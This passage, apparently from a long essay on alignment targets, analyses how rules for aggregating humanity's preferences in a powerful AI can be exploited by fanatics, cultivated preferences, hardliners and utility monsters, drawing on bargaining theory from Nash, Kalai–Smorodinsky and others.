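Harm must also take few resources to inflict. Yudkowsky uses the term "negative skew" for cases where the resources that could make someone's life better by 1 unit could make it worse by 100. This seems true of people today, most of whom would refuse a day of the worst pain in exchange for a day of the greatest pleasure. A commenter on Cederborg's argument thinks minds designed for happiness might have less of this skew. If the same resources could do equal good and harm, spoilers could take everything only if they made up half the population, but a smaller group could still ask for twice its share.

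The argument also assumes that delegates will make concessions to avoid harm. Bostrom's delegates do, because their job is to get the best deal they can under the gamble they think they face. Real people sometimes refuse such concessions on principle, and designers could build the same refusal into the delegates. Miriam's parents would then have no reason to teach her hatred, since it would win no concessions. A born fanatic would still vote the same way, because he wants heretics in hell whether or not anyone offers him something better. If the heretics' delegates refused to bargain with him, they would be accepting what they believed was a real chance of hell.

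Yudkowsky's 1% is only an illustration, but there is some evidence of how many people hold such views. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently favored endless torment for the wicked. They thought people ought to build a hell if there were none, picked "forever" in a separate question about how long the pain should last, and said at least 1% of humanity deserved it. For groups of that size, the threshold is a harm ratio of only six to eight.

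Those answers don't show that one person in eight is a spoiler. The respondents gave their present opinions, not their extrapolated ones, and they wanted to punish people they considered evil, who might be a small part of humanity. Everyone else would make concessions to prevent this only if they cared about the victims or feared being among them. Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss the fanatics as purely hypothetical.

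### Choosing a different baseline

The simplest remedy is to drop the imaginary draw and let delegates know that the majority will win. A few fanatics would then have no leverage, but neither would any other minority. A united 51% could do whatever it liked to the other 49%, which the draw was meant to prevent. Cederborg regards an AI without the draw as a different kind of AI with serious problems of its own.

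Designers could instead keep the bargaining and change what happens when it fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, one of which gives each party the value of its worst available outcome. This would go very badly if some parties were fanatics, because the heretics would compare every deal with the certainty of hell instead of a 1% chance of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a narrower version that ignores any option if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. This version would not rule out hell either, since every alternative is worse for the fanatics.

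A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposed using how a typical person lives as the baseline, which means being kind to your family, telling white lies, cheating a little on your taxes and not murdering anyone. For an AI acting for all of humanity, the closest equivalent is the world as it would be without a superintelligence.

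This no-AI baseline is an improvement. Suppose life without the AI is worth 0.2 to everyone else. They would refuse any deal worth less than that, however badly the fanatics wanted to hurt them, because refusing would no longer expose them to hell. The calculation no longer includes what the fanatics would do with unlimited power.

But this works only if the no-AI world is tolerable. If that world is worth −5, perhaps because a rival project would soon release something terrible, people would accept a lot of punishment to escape it. The new baseline also favors those who would be happiest without the AI. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, a party that gains little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. A sect that cared nothing for the AI's benefits could therefore demand more than people who needed its medicine.

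### Leaving nobody worse off

A stricter proposal keeps the random draw but lets the winner choose only changes that make nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement if it also makes at least one person better off. The winner could not choose to hurt heretics, because that would make the heretics worse off.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objects that this would rule out everything else as well. Among billions of people, whatever a powerful AI does will be worse for somebody, even if it does nothing. Two fanatics could be enough to prevent the AI from helping anyone. Suppose everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them, and each thinks that a world run by an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than a world without the AI. Any improvement in anybody's life would then make one of the two worse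 off by his own standards.

This could happen only if the two refused all compensation. Few people are that rigid, but the designers can't assume that none of the billions in the extrapolation base are. If the fanatics would accept compensation, the AI could offer it in exchange for their consent, but it would then be rewarding their hatred again.

Designers might therefore require the consent of only some people, which would leave everyone else unprotected. Suppose that only two people's consent is required, that of an altruist who wants the average life to go as well as possible and that of a fanatic who thinks half of humanity are heretics. Without the AI, every life is worth −5. The fanatic proposes an AI that would raise half of humanity to 10 and lower the heretics to −18. The average rises to −4, so the altruist agrees, although half of humanity would have been better off without the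 AI. Cederborg would rather include everyone and ignore most hostile preferences about other people, which changes which preferences the AI counts and leaves the baseline as it is.

### Banning blackmail

In an early comment reproduced in the 2014 discussion, Bostrom wrote that he and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had not fully specified what that meant. Yudkowsky also worried about threats. As another contributor describes his concern, a delegate could threaten to vote against something important so that the others would rush to trade for its vote.

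A ban might stop that delegate, who would vote no only to extract a concession, but it wouldn't stop Cederborg's fanatics. One test for blackmail is whether a delegate would vote the same way if nobody offered concessions, and the fanatics' delegates would still vote for the maximum punishment. They don't need to threaten anyone, because the heretics' delegates can foresee that vote and will make the first offer.

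A broader ban on delegates profiting from any outcome that others dread would also cover the forty delegates who wanted Kira to have the pork pie, and any other minority that wins a concession because others dislike what it would choose. The designers would have to decide which wishes were too harmful to bargain with, and they couldn't use a rule against threats to decide that.

### Would anyone still want it?

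Some commenters doubt the problem would ever arise. One guesses that no person's extrapolated volition would include eternal torture, because the people who call for it are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Many people whose wish depends on a false belief about what God commands, or about the people they hate, probably would change their minds. But someone can believe that wicked people deserve to suffer without making a factual mistake, so that belief could survive extrapolation, as Miriam's conviction about the Moon could.

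The same commenter argues that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little. That would be reassuring under majority rule, but under the random-dictator baseline, a group a tenth the size can make up for its smaller numbers with a harm ratio about ten times as high, and a superintelligence might be able to make a ratio that high possible. At a ratio of a million, about eight thousand people out of eight billion would be enough to make everyone else accept getting nothing.

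## Does becoming less willing to compromise pay?

Spoilers gain by wanting something that terrifies everyone else. A party that wishes nobody harm can also try to gain, by becoming harder to satisfy. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes bargaining as largely a struggle to convince the other side that one cannot retreat. A party can't fool an AI that reads minds by pretending to be harder to satisfy, but it could actually stop being content with less.

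Suppose an AI must divide a new island between an order of monks and an equal number of farmers, and nobody may use any of it until the two groups agree. The farmers value every acre equally, so a share x of the island is worth x to them. The monks are easier to please, because land for a first monastery matters much more to them than land for a second. The remaining 1 − x is worth √(1 − x) to them, so a quarter of the island would satisfy them half as much as the whole.

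### Two formulas for a deal

John Nash's rule from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the baseline. Here the baseline is worth nothing to either side, so the product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when the farmers' share, x, is 2/3 and the monks get a third of the island. At an even split, giving the farmers another hundredth of the island would raise their gain by 2% and lower the monks' by only 1%, so the product would go up. When the farmers have two-thirds, both percentages are 1.5%.

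*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. Both sides value the whole island at 1, so the rule sets x equal to √(1 − x). The farmers get about 62% of the island and the monks 38%, and each side is 62% as satisfied as the whole island would make it.

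Doubling all the monks' utilities wouldn't change either division, so these rules don't need the common scale that caused trouble for Ann and Ben. But the divisions do depend on how quickly a party's satisfaction levels off as its share grows. The monks are risk-averse, because they prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter of the island to a coin toss for all of it. The farmers are risk-neutral, because they value a guaranteed half as much as the coin toss.

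### Teaching the novices to want more

The abbot now teaches his novices that every acre is equally holy. Once the monks sincerely believe this, they are risk-neutral too, and both rules split the island in half. The abbot still has his old tastes, and he is pleased because the value to him of the monks' land under Nash's rule rises from √(1/3), or 0.58, to √(1/2), or 0.71.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this happens generally with two parties. Under either rule, a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse, as Kıbrıs explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008). *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers parties who can misstate their utilities. If they divide a single good by Nash's rule, and neither may claim to enjoy gambling, each does best by claiming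 to be risk-neutral, whatever the other does, and the abbot's teaching has the same effect as falsely making that claim.

He could go further and raise novices who care mainly about large holdings. Suppose the AI could offer only fixed shares. If a share s were worth s² to the novices, Nash's rule would give them two-thirds of the island. If it were worth s⁹, they would get nine-tenths. But an AI that can offer lotteries would toss a coin for the whole island. In the s² case, the toss is worth 0.5 to each side, while the fixed split is worth only 0.44 to the novices and 0.33 to the farmers, so both would prefer the toss. Novices who saw no value in anything less than the whole island would get the same even chance.

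Switching to another familiar formula would not raise this cap. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch considers rules that waste nothing, treat the parties alike and ignore the scale of their utilities. When the best available deals are all lotteries between the two sides' favorites, every such rule gives each side at least half of what its favorite is worth to it.

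By the abbot's own tastes, an even chance of the whole island is worth 0.5, which is less than the 0.58 he started with. He should have stopped at risk-neutrality. A risk-neutral founder would have no reason to go further either, because he would value the coin toss no more than half the island.

The cap is higher against an opponent who is easily satisfied. If the farmers had the monks' original tastes, risk-neutral novices would get two-thirds of the island under Nash's rule, and novices who saw no value in less than three-quarters would get three-quarters for certain. Nash's rule guarantees each of two parties at least half the satisfaction of its best outcome, and these farmers get that much from a quarter of the island. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, novices who saw no value in less than three-quarters would have only a two-in-three chance of getting it. Risk-neutral novices would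 do better, getting 62% for certain.

### When caution pays

In all these cases, a party gets nothing without a deal and can do no worse with one. Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that caution can become an advantage when a deal might leave a party worse off than no deal. A party that fears this risk more needs better terms before it will agree.

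Two groups disagree over A and B, and the only possible deals are lotteries between the two. Each group values its favorite at 1, the other option at −0.5 and no deal at 0. Nash's rule gives each favorite a 50% chance. If B's supporters come to dislike A more, valuing it at −0.8, B's chance rises to 56%. They gain because they can refuse the lottery and avoid any risk of A. Under the random-dictator baseline, the same change would weaken their position.

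If a movement expects an AI to use the current world as the starting point for bargaining, it might teach its members to fear the other side's plans, without having to teach them to want more for themselves.

### The same change in a large group

The abbot gained more under Nash's rule than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because he had more to recover. But in a large group, becoming less willing to compromise brings a much larger gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

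Suppose a hundred orders of monks, all with the original tastes, divide the island so that each gets 1%. If one order becomes risk-neutral, Nash's rule gives it 1.98%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 9.6%, because that rule gives every order the same fraction of the satisfaction it would get from its best outcome. The other orders each reach 9.6% of their maximum satisfaction with 0.91% of the island, but the risk-neutral order needs 9.6% of the island to reach the same level.

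The difference between the two rules grows with the number of people. If eight billion people all had the monks' tastes and one became risk-neutral, that person would get twice an equal share under Nash's rule and about 89,000 times an equal share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nobody else would lose much, so the first person to try it would meet little resistance. An AI that used Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule for humanity would give a great deal to whoever's satisfaction levelled off most slowly as their share grew.

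### Letting the parties choose their threats

So far the baseline has been fixed. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the two parties set it jointly by announcing what each would do if talks failed. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues explain in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994) that such a model assumes the parties can bind themselves to their threats as well as to their agreements.

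If the parties can also pay each other in something like money, they will choose whatever earns them the largest total, s, and split the improvement over the baseline equally. When the baseline gives a to one party and b to the other, the first ends up with

a + (s − a − b)/2 = (s + a − b)/2

The first party therefore wants to make a − b as large as possible. It will choose a threat that would leave it worse off by 1 if the threat would leave the other party worse off by more than 1.

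*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an example in which two players can earn 6 between them. If they play for themselves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. But the first player can also wreck the game, leaving both with nothing. This threat makes the baseline 0 for each, and the first player gets 3. In a second version, the first player can lose 1 by wrecking the game, and he gets only 2.5. If he trained himself not to mind that loss, he would get 3 again, so this rule rewards people for not caring what a breakdown would do to them.

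In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) call the resulting division the "coco" value because it combines a cooperative part with a competitive one. They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors, who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. If both go to the beach, they split the customers equally and make $300 and $100. Their combined profit is highest, at $680, if the more profitable vendor goes to the beach and the other goes to the airport.

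The cooperative part gives each of them half of this total, or $340. The competitive part moves $100 from the weaker vendor to the stronger one, which is half the gap between their earnings when both go to the beach. The stronger vendor ends up with $440 and the weaker with $240, of which $80 comes from selling hot dogs and $160 from staying off the beach. In a longer paper with the same title, Kalai and Kalai (2013) show that the major theories of two-party bargaining with chosen threats all give this same division when the parties can pay each other.

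An AI that used the coco value would work out each side's most effective threat, even if nobody on that side would ever make it. People who wished no one harm would benefit from being able to do harm at little loss to themselves. The AI would also have to add and subtract different people's payoffs, so it would still need a common scale. Designers can avoid both problems by fixing the baseline themselves, but then they have to defend their choice.

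### Claims people refuse to trade

These formulas assume that people will give up some of what they want for enough of something else, or at least accept a gamble. But many people say there are things they would never trade. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) examines how such people react when they are offered a trade.

The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants disliked nearly everything the researchers proposed, but some rejected any trade over the disputed issue, however much their people would benefit. The researchers called these participants moral absolutists. Absolutists about giving up land made up 46% of the settlers, and absolutists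 about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return made up 54% of the students. About four in five refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For settlers, the first version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank in a two-state settlement. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

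Money made the deal more acceptable to non-absolutists, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, whether they were settlers, students or refugees. A sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that students would report intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that settlers would intensely support violence by about three-quarters.

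Participants in these experiments couldn't hold out for a better offer, so the results don't show directly whether a sacred claim wins concessions. They do suggest which concessions would be worth making. An absolutist who refuses a large sum of money may still soften in response to an apology, but giving that apology may violate the other side's sacred values. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from 2006 in which each speaker wanted the other side to make the first concession. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Palestinian government, wanted Israel to apologize for 1948 before any talks on the right of return.

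*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* uses a different method and gives a more hopeful picture. It reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals combined recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state with measures such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites and prisoner releases. These generally did better than deals for an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. But the results describe each public as a whole, and a deal that suits most of a public may still enrage its absolutists. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, find that differences over sacred values make disputes much harder to resolve. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of this research, concludes that business-like negotiation would probably fail in such conflicts.

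On balance, treating a value as sacred seems more likely to prevent agreement than to improve its terms. An AI that read people's values might also find that some people who call a value sacred would compromise on it, in which case calling it sacred would gain them nothing. In earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, people were fairly good at finding ways to compromise on values they called sacred, and some psychologists concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred".

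A person who refused every offer and every gamble would get the baseline, which is the outcome if talks fail. That is a good result for people whose claim is already satisfied by the baseline. Miriam can keep the Moon empty by rejecting every offer if building there requires everyone's agreement, but she gains nothing by refusing if others are free to build when talks fail.

### If everyone holds out

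When two parties with the monks' original tastes divide an island, they get half each. If both become risk-neutral, they still get half each, so neither gains from the teaching. But neither can safely skip it, because under Nash's rule, if only one party becomes risk-neutral, the other gets just a third.

The outcome can also be reasonable when there are several goods to divide. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyzes two parties who can misstate their utilities under a class of rules that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The stable results include the divisions the parties would reach if each began with the same budget and bought what it liked at market prices. In those divisions, neither party is worse off than with an equal share of everything, even though both have misstated their utilities.

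*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this to larger groups and to public goods, which everyone shares, but shows that distortion can leave everybody worse off. In one example, two parties spend 0.7 of their combined wealth on a public good when both would have been happier with 0.8. The example uses an artificial rule that gives the decision to one party or the other depending on what they declare, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen under Nash's rule.

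Parties do more damage when they go past risk-neutrality and become risk-seeking. If both orders of monks raise novices with all-or-nothing preferences, the AI tosses a coin to decide which order gets the whole island. Measured by the abbots' original preferences, each order's expected utility falls from 0.71 to 0.5, and the order that loses the toss has nowhere to live.

Outcomes are even worse if the hardliners also refuse to gamble. For example, people might meet in pairs to divide something, with hardliners refusing any share below two-thirds and everyone else being flexible. Two flexible people take half each, and a flexible person lets a hardliner have two-thirds, but two hardliners get nothing. A person gains by becoming a hardliner as long as fewer than a third of the population are hardliners already. Once they reach a third, one meeting in nine ends without a deal, and people average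 four-ninths instead of the half they would get if everyone were flexible. The risk of a breakdown also restrains the parties in Rasmusen (2020), *Back to Bargaining Basics*, where each chooses how tough to be and more toughness makes a breakdown more likely. Two similar parties split evenly, while a more risk-averse party gets less.

Hardliners would do far worse with an AI bargaining on behalf of all humanity than in a population that meets in pairs. Nash's rule multiplies everyone's gains together, so if one person gains nothing from any possible deal, the product is zero for every deal and the rule can't choose between them. The designers would have to leave that person out for the rule to work, so someone who had refused every offer would have no influence on the result.

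## Can one very strong preference outweigh billions of ordinary ones?

One person who refuses every offer can't block an AI that adds up everyone's utilities, because a single zero barely changes a sum over billions of people. But such an AI is vulnerable to someone whose gains are so large that nobody else's matter. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such beings utility monsters in 1974. If a monster gains ten billion units whenever eight billion people each give up one, a rule that maximizes the total will make them all give it up.

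Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that software could make these monsters real. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind on fast hardware might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out boredom and give it pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Humans evolved under weaker selection for such intense pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves those chances as much.

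If well-being consists of getting what one wants, designers could also give a mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a particular red button once. But once somebody has pressed the button, this mind has no use for anything more, so a single such mind takes almost nothing from anybody else.

A mind with superhumanly strong preferences would be more dangerous, but it is hard to say what such strength means, because "a billion times stronger" has no meaning without a common scale. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom never really show that digital minds could have stronger preferences than humans. It also argues that they confuse a single being that outweighs humanity with a large group that does. Digital minds might outweigh humans by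 outnumbering them, even if none got more from a resource than a human does. Limiting each being's weight would not prevent this, though it would stop a single being from outweighing humanity.

### Two ways to give everyone an equal say

For Ann and Ben's ice creams, the AI used range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) defend this method formally in *Relative Utilitarianism*. One of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken this condition, mainly so that the strength of preferences can count. They then prove that the only rule satisfying their versions of Arrow's conditions is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them.

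Under this rule, nobody can move the total by more than 1. A monster that wants cookies a billion times as much as Ben wants vanilla can't move it any more than Ben can.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord share the aim of giving everyone equal influence but think range normalisation fails to achieve it. Most of their examples involve moral theories instead of people. In one, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory on which the best possible result is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

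For the absolutist theory, this lie spans the full range from best to worst, so it counts as 1. For the utilitarian theory, saving a family of four counts as about four lives out of twenty billion, or 0.0000000002. Under range normalisation, Sophie therefore should not lie, even if she gives the absolutist theory only a one in a hundred million chance of being right. If the theories were people, one absolutist would outvote nearly five billion utilitarians on this question.

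Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities to have the same standard deviation. This measures how far a person's utilities typically lie from their average. Ann's utilities for nothing, vanilla and chocolate are 0, 5 and 8, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Ben's are 0, 6 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the AI divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation and adds the results, chocolate beats vanilla by 4.33 to 3.80.

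If there are m options, the squared distances of each person's scores from their own average must add up to m. Anyone who puts more emphasis on one option therefore has less left for the others.

One argument for variance normalisation is geometric. If each person's utilities are the coordinates of a point, with one dimension per option, then people who don't care what happens all lie on a single line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a person's say by their distance from that line, which is equal for everyone when the standard deviations are equal. But this depends on using ordinary straight-line distance, and another standard measure leads back to range normalisation. They also borrow an argument from the study of voting power. They consider how much a person would gain, by their own standards, from a tiny amount of extra weight if they knew nothing about what the others wanted. Only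 variance normalisation makes this gain the same for everyone.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about earlier work with the same three researchers, reports that variance normalisation also resists exaggeration to some extent, as long as people don't know what others want, but that no normalisation resists lying in every situation. Because changing preferences is equivalent to lying about them, no normalisation can resist cultivated preferences in every situation either.

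### Bob and his one outcome

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers Bob, who wants the AI to build one exact successor as soon as possible and hand it complete control. He gives this outcome full value and every other outcome none. For most people, small changes to a world they love usually leave it almost as good, so they rate many outcomes close to the best and many close to the worst.

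With all m units of his budget on one outcome, Bob puts it about √m above everything else. Someone who finds half the outcomes good and half bad puts each good one 1 above the average and each bad one 1 below, a gap of 2. If N such people all dislike Bob's outcome and agree on a better one, they lose 2N between them when Bob gets his way. He therefore wins when √m > 2N, or

m > 4N²

Bob needs about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options to win against eight billion people. An AI could easily have that many, because 68 yes-or-no details about the future produce more combinations than that. Bob then gets whatever outcome he wants, even if everyone else thinks it is the worst one possible.

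Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider two other scales, on which Bob needs even fewer options. He needs 32 billion if the AI equalizes the average gap between two options, and 16 billion if it equalizes the average distance from each person's median option.

The voting-power argument doesn't show that others are safe from Bob, because it concerns a party that adds very little weight to a decision, while Bob's preference for one outcome can outweigh everyone else's wishes combined. The problem is much less likely to arise among moral theories, since a person like Sophie usually chooses between a few actions.

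A real person would find it hard to have preferences like Bob's. If Bob also slightly preferred half of the remaining outcomes to the other half, that preference would use up part of his budget. If his main wish were a thousand times as strong as this slight preference, he could outvote at most about a thousand ordinary people, however many options there were. To outvote eight billion, his main wish would have to be more than eight billion times as strong, so even a faint preference about lunch might be enough to stop him. But a developer could create a digital mind with only one wish, and if the AI counted that mind, that wish would determine the outcome.

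Bob's opponents could use the same trick. A single person who hated Bob's outcome and was indifferent between all the others would cancel Bob's influence exactly. But then every faction would need someone like Bob, plus one person to hate each rival faction's outcome, and the AI would decide humanity's future by counting people who are indifferent between almost all outcomes.

### What counts as one option?

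Bob's power depends on how finely the AI divides up the possibilities. Suppose there are a hundred options and he has five opponents, each of whom finds half the options good. His outcome is worth 10.05 to him and the five together lose 10, so he wins. If the AI splits his outcome into two versions that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, he has two good options out of 101. Each is then worth only 7.2 to him, and he can beat only three opponents. If the AI instead splits every outcome except his in this way, his outcome is worth 14.1 to him and he can beat seven.

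Whoever writes the list of options can choose the winner by duplicating options, without changing anyone's wishes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds that duplicates affect every one of the five normalisations it studies except range normalisation, which depends only on each person's best and worst options.

The usual remedy for duplicated options is to give each option a weight, so that two copies share the weight of one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* suggests that duplicates would then matter less. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use as weights the probabilities a decision-maker would assign before learning anything about the world, which don't change as evidence comes in. For a group, the method would have to use the same probabilities for everybody's utilities, even if people disagreed about them.

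The dispute is then about the weights rather than the list. If the outcome Bob wants has probability p, his gap is about 1/√p. He can beat five opponents at a probability of 1%, and nearly five hundred at one in a million. His influence grows as his wish becomes less likely, so a faction could gain by making its demands more specific.

### Sharpening under range normalisation

Range normalisation stops Bob from outweighing everyone else, because he can add at most 1 to the total, and two people who feel as strongly the other way will beat him. But it still rewards people for sharpening their preferences, which means moving the options in the middle of their scale towards 0 or 1.

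Three people rate A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and two others rate them at 0, 1 and 0. B beats A by 3.8 to 3. If two of the three come to see B as no better than C, B's total falls to 2.6 and A wins. Judged by their original tastes, these two converts now get an outcome worth 1 instead of 0.6. With only one convert, B would still have won with 3.2, so this strategy suits an organised group better than one person acting alone. Variance normalisation makes sharpening slightly less effective, since it lowers the weight a convert gives to A from 2.43 to 2.12, but the winners here are the same.

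A losing option can still change which option wins, as with Ben's strawberry. Without C, the three would rate B at 0, and A would win by three to two.

A group can also gain by concentrating on a single question. Suppose Miriam and her fellow believers care only about keeping the Moon empty, which would set everyone else back by a thousandth of their range. Each believer can then outvote almost a thousand other people, so the group would need to make up about one person in a thousand to win. They are far too few at one in a million, but they no longer need to wish anyone harm.

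When people are dividing something, one of them can get a larger share by wanting less of it. A range-normalised sum also gives each of the hundred orders of monks 1% of the island. If one order becomes risk-neutral, which helped it under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it now gets nothing, because extra land raises the other orders' satisfaction about five times as fast. But if its novices learn to value every acre equally up to a limit of 18% of the island, and to want nothing beyond that, the AI gives them the full 18%, because each acre up to the limit adds more to their satisfaction than to anyone else's. Among eight billion people with the monks' original tastes, one person who chose the best limit would get about 179,000 times an equal share.

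This advantage may disappear when everyone uses the same tactic. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who divide goods under this rule. Each can report any utilities, as long as they never rise faster as that person's share grows. The stable results include the same equal-budget divisions as under the bargaining rules, and under some conditions these are the only stable results.

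*Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests that range normalisation invites extortion because it gives so much importance to the worst possible outcome. A commenter there worries that the rule gives overwhelming weight to anyone who doesn't care about bad outcomes.

Spoilers could make this happen. For 99 people out of 100, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If hell is on the list, even though nobody proposes it, the step from nothing to heaven covers only 1/101 of each person's range. The hundredth person wants all the resources and doesn't care what happens to anyone else. If he gets them, he gains 1 and the others lose 99/101 in total, so the AI gives him everything. This is almost the same threshold as under the random-dictator baseline, but this man only has to not mind hell, rather than want it.

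### Louis and his claret

Philosophers of equality similarly argued about whether people could strengthen their claims by changing their tastes. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality*, attacked the idea that a just society gives everyone equal welfare. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, discusses Dworkin's leading example, Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare.

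Suppose Louis and a friend share £300, and at first each gets one unit of welfare from every pound. A rule that equalizes welfare gives them £150 each. After Louis's training, a unit costs him £2, so the rule has to give him £200 and his friend £100.

Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, asks why anybody would cultivate expensive tastes. Louis has more money, but his welfare has fallen from 150 units to 100. Dworkin supposes that Louis thinks the new tastes will make his life better in some other way. Cultivated preferences likewise benefit someone only when judged by some other standard, such as the tastes Ben had before the winter.

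Kaplow notes that a rule that adds up welfare treats expensive tastes in the opposite way. A pound now does the friend twice as much good as it does Louis, so in this example Louis gets nothing. People would do better to develop cheap tastes, and Kaplow points out that everyone would be better off if they all did. Under range normalisation, Louis's training makes no difference, because he and his friend each value the whole £300 at 1. Only changes in the shape of people's preferences affect the result, as when the monks learned to stop at 18%.

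Dworkin would give people equal resources and let them pay for their own tastes. Cohen agrees that Louis should get nothing extra, but only because Louis chose his expensive taste. Cohen would subsidise Paul, who loves photography and can't afford it, because Paul couldn't help hating the cheaper hobby of fishing.

Cohen's test would deny Ben any advantage from the dislike of chocolate he worked to acquire. It is less clear how the test would treat Miriam, who didn't choose her upbringing, though her parents did. Dworkin's answer doesn't depend on where a taste came from, but it works best for things that people can divide into equal shares, and whether the Moon stays empty is not one of them.

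### Should a thermostat count as much as a person?

Shulman and Bostrom accept that methods like variance normalisation mostly prevent a being from becoming a super-beneficiary through the strength of its preferences, but they raise three objections. The methods use only the structure of preferences, so a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. They also leave out emotion, which people rely on when they judge how much they or others want something. And they give powerful parties with good alternatives no more weight than parties that lack both, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate.

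These complaints are all fair, but correcting for any of them would give people a new way to game the rules. If the AI gave more weight to emotional intensity, parents could raise more passionate children, which was already a danger under Yudkowsky's 2004 weights. If it favored complexity, developers could make minds more complicated. If it favored power, factions would have a reason to arm themselves. Shulman and Bostrom themselves worry that weighting people by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable.

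Some comparisons between minds may still be possible. A commenter on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests copying a human brain into software and then altering the copy in steps, each designed to make its experiences more intense. Anyone who accepted every step would have to agree that the final mind felt more than the original person did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow that a monster's preferences could really be stronger, but they write that people might still think it unfair to let it dominate and might scale it down.

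### Multiplying instead of adding

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) suggests a way to avoid choosing a scale for people's utilities. Adding utilities is vulnerable to a Cookie Monster who gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie. A rule that helps whoever is worst off is vulnerable to Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything. Even the best possible world gives Oscar only a tiny fraction of a unit of utility, so nearly all resources go to trying to cheer him up. Rescaling people's utilities can create or remove either problem.

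Garrabrant proposes choosing the option with the highest Nash product. Rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change which option that is, so the Cookie Monster's bazillions make no difference. Garrabrant also shows that utilities can always be rescaled so that both of the other rules pick the same option as the product.

For example, Nash's rule gave the farmers two-thirds of the island, worth 0.67 to them, and the monks a third, worth 0.58 to them. If the AI divides each side's utilities by that side's figure, both sides score exactly 1 under this split. No other split of the island gives a higher total on this scale or leaves the worse-off side with more than 1.

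The product also handles Bob well, provided the AI can use lotteries. Suppose the other N people all agree on one good outcome and see Bob's as no better than the baseline. If his outcome gets probability p, the product is p(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is largest when p is 1/(N + 1). Bob's outcome then has about a one in eight billion chance, however many options are on the list.

Garrabrant's method still needs a zero point for each person, and he has no settled way to choose one. It also needs a weight for each person, which he finds hard to assign when it is uncertain who will exist.

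## Can a faction gain weight by adding copies or children?

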